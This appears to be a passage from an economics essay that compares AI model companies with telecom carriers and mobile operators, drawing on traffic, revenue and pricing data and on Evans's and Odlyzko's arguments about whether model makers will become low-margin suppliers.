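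Odlyzko's impression is that much of the fibre laid around 2000 never carried data, because better fibre came onto the market. Carriers had often buried four conduits and filled only one, and some later ran the better fibre through the empty ones. If AI companies build too much, their buildings and power connections may also stay useful longer than their chips.

Online companies became the biggest users of the cables and then started to build their own, so the carriers' fastest-growing customers became their competitors. Content and cloud companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, accounted for 75% of the international capacity in use in 2025, according to TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution*. Google first invested in an undersea cable that opened in 2010. Mauldin (2026), in *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*, counts more than 60 cables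 in which such companies have a stake, up from 20 in 2017.

### Mobile data: 410 times the traffic

Americans used about 410 times as much mobile data in 2025 as in 2010. Operators' revenue grew far less, from $170.6 billion in 2007, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, to $179.1 billion in 2017, according to CTIA, the mobile industry's trade association. The two organisations may not count the same companies, but revenue clearly lagged behind inflation.

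The next table combines that CTIA survey with figures from CTIA (2020) and an earlier CTIA survey. Revenue per gigabyte is total revenue divided by data traffic. This overstates the price of data, especially in the early years, because total revenue includes calls and texts.

| Year | Data traffic (billion gigabytes) | Revenue | Revenue per gigabyte | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.2 | $189 billion | $59 | $33 billion |
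| 2014 | 4.1 | $188 billion | $46 | $32 billion |
| 2015 | 9.6 | $192 billion | $20 | $32 billion |
| 2016 | 13.7 | $189 billion | $14 | $26 billion |
| 2017 | 15.7 | $179 billion | $11 | $26 billion |

IEEE ComSoc reports that traffic grew by 32% in 2024, to 132 billion gigabytes, and by 20% in 2025, to 159.3 billion. CTIA's *2025 Annual Survey Highlights* (2025) says the price per megabyte fell by 62% between 2020 and 2024. Traffic roughly tripled over the same period. If that price is an average over all traffic, revenue rose by about 19%, roughly as much as consumer prices.

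The operators survived because their costs per gigabyte fell too. Between 2014 and 2017 they invested $116 billion, and annual traffic rose by 12.5 billion gigabytes. Over the next four years they invested $121 billion, according to CTIA's *2022 Annual Survey* (2022), and annual traffic rose by 37.7 billion gigabytes. Investment per extra gigabyte of annual traffic fell from $9.30 to $3.20. These figures exclude government licences to use radio frequencies. Fortune (2016) reported that operators were expected to spend $30 billion or more on them at a single auction.

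### From unlimited data to meters and back

AT&T sold the first iPhones in 2007 with unlimited data. By 2010 its network was congested, and it stopped offering unlimited plans to new smartphone customers, charging them $25 a month for two gigabytes instead. Verizon made a similar change in 2011. Metering discouraged the heaviest use while capacity was scarce, and it let operators charge higher prices to customers who wanted more data.

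But customers found it hard to know how many gigabytes they needed. One review of phone bills cited by Fortune estimated that 85% of consumers paid for more data than they needed and left an average of 1.6 gigabytes a month unused. Operators earned money from that unused data without carrying it, so they were in no hurry to bring back unlimited plans.

Competition forced them to. T-Mobile used unlimited data to win customers, and Verizon and AT&T brought back their own unlimited plans for all customers in February 2017. The operators could still slow down the heaviest users when the network was busy. Traffic grew by 14% in 2017 and by 82% in 2018, so the new plans may have increased use with a delay. Average monthly revenue per connection fell from $48.79 in 2013 to $38.66 in 2017, partly because more of the connections were for tablets and other data-only devices.

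AI subscriptions with weekly limits work in much the same way. If computing becomes plentiful, competitors may raise those limits until subscribers stop noticing them, and subscribers would then have less reason to pay for a more expensive plan.

### Why phone makers and online services earned more

What customers pay for a message has little to do with how much data it uses. Odlyzko compared what American customers paid per megabyte for different services in the early 2000s:

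| Service | Revenue per megabyte |
|---|---|
| Text messages | $3,000 |
| Mobile calls | $3.50 |
| Landline calls | $0.08 |
| Broadband internet | $0.025 |

Operators could charge these prices only while they controlled the service. Smartphones let other companies send the same messages over the internet. When a customer switched to WhatsApp, the operator lost the revenue from their texts. The messages used almost none of the customer's data allowance, because five hundred short texts contain less than a tenth of a megabyte.

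Operators couldn't easily charge the online companies either. American net neutrality rules, which the industry was fighting in court in 2016, limited their ability to charge major websites for reaching customers. A social network could sell more advertising when people spent more time on their phones, while the operator usually collected the same monthly fee.

Apple was in a better position than the operators because customers wanted the iPhone in particular. They could change operators and keep the same phone, apps and photos, but switching to another kind of phone meant learning a new system and buying some apps again. Apple also took a commission of up to 30% on many app sales. The operators had paid for the networks the iPhone relied on, but their customers could get much the same connection from a competitor.

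### Evans's argument for the mobile comparison

In July 2026, Evans argued that mobile data is a better comparison for AI than fibre. Carriers built fibre far ahead of demand, whereas AI companies are building computing capacity far behind it. More importantly, most of the cost of fibre was in digging trenches, and carriers could add traffic cheaply afterwards. Mobile operators had to keep buying equipment as use grew, just as AI companies have to keep buying chips.

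Mobile operators also had a surge in use about 15 years ago that overwhelmed their networks and made them change their prices. Like AI companies, they charge for a unit that means little to customers. A megabyte or a token measures the seller's cost rather than the value of what the customer is doing, so Evans expects AI companies to replace token pricing with bundles of some kind.

The mobile industry has about $1 trillion of revenue and $200 billion of capital spending a year. Yet Evans says the operators' shares "have gone nowhere" while the companies that built products on their networks captured the value. Evans thinks model companies are heading the same way, because several of them make frontier models with similar abilities and none yet has an advantage that would keep it ahead, such as a network effect, which makes a product more useful as more people join. Once the shortage of computing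 eases, they would become low-margin suppliers to companies that choose freely between models.

Evans says this outcome could change if the cost of frontier models drove out most competitors, one company developed better products than the rest, or governments restricted open-weight models. Evans's warning about analogies applies to mobile too, but the comparison shows that companies can supply an indispensable technology and still earn only modest profits.

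The contrast with fibre is weaker than Evans suggests, because fibre also looked scarce before the crash. In 1997, UUNet's chief scientist predicted that "demand will far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future", and within five years almost all the fibre was idle. OpenRouter's weekly tokens grew about 46-fold between December 2025 and November 2026. Anyone who plans data centres by extrapolating that growth could repeat UUNet's mistake, especially since most of the tokens agents process are text they have already read.

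Long contracts can also turn a marginal cost into a fixed one. Suppose an hour on a chip costs an AI company $2, of which 30 cents is for electricity and the rest is for a contract it can't cancel. If the chip would otherwise stand idle, the company gains by selling the hour at any price above 30 cents, so competing sellers could drive prices far below $2. Anthropic can't cancel most of its largest contracts. But a glut of chips should end sooner than the fibre glut did, because chips become outdated within years.

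### Models differ more than megabytes

A web page looks the same on every mobile network, but two models can give very different answers. Fable scores nearly twice as high as Opus on the Remote Labor Index, so a company with the kind of work the index tests has a good reason to pay extra for Fable. This difference in quality is so far the best reason to doubt that tokens will become a commodity like mobile data.

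The advantage depends on the task and may not last. On GDPval-AA, the test of professional work, the top four models' scores are within each other's margins of error. A mobile operator with poor coverage can take years to catch up because it has to build masts and buy licences, while an AI company can replace its model overnight.

Having few competitors may not protect prices either. Regulators often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares, which gives 2,500 for four companies of equal size. According to Telecompetitor, the American mobile market scored 2,873 at the end of 2011. The consumer price index for mobile service still fell by 3.6% that year. OpenAI and Anthropic receive 86% of corporate AI spending, so that market must score at least 3,700, yet the two companies are already in a price war.

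Business customers can also change models more easily than most people could change mobile operators, which often tied customers to two-year contracts. Consumers may be more loyal, out of habit. Odlyzko writes that the phone company Qwest sold its printed directories for about $7 billion in 2002 to avoid bankruptcy. The directories had margins of 63%, although the same information was already online. Odlyzko attributes such profits partly to customers' inertia. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users could be similarly valuable to OpenAI if it finds a better way to earn money from them.

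### Model companies that sell finished products

Mobile operators and other carriers invented few of the services that made their networks popular. Odlyzko credits users with creating email, the web, browsers, search engines and the music-sharing service Napster. Model companies have done much better. Menlo estimates that they receive about two thirds of what businesses spend on coding products and office chatbots, the two largest markets for AI applications.

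This is strong evidence that AI will not simply repeat the history of mobile data. A developer that sells a finished coding agent can charge for the work the agent does, and it keeps the savings when tokens become cheaper to produce. It can also design the agent and the model to work together, which gives customers a reason to keep using both.

Model companies have a weaker hold on customers such as Fin, Cursor and Harvey, which have trained specialised models of their own. These customers are doing what online companies did when they built their own cables, but they can start much more cheaply. An undersea cable can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before it carries any data, while a software company can download an open-weight model and pay only to train it further and run it.
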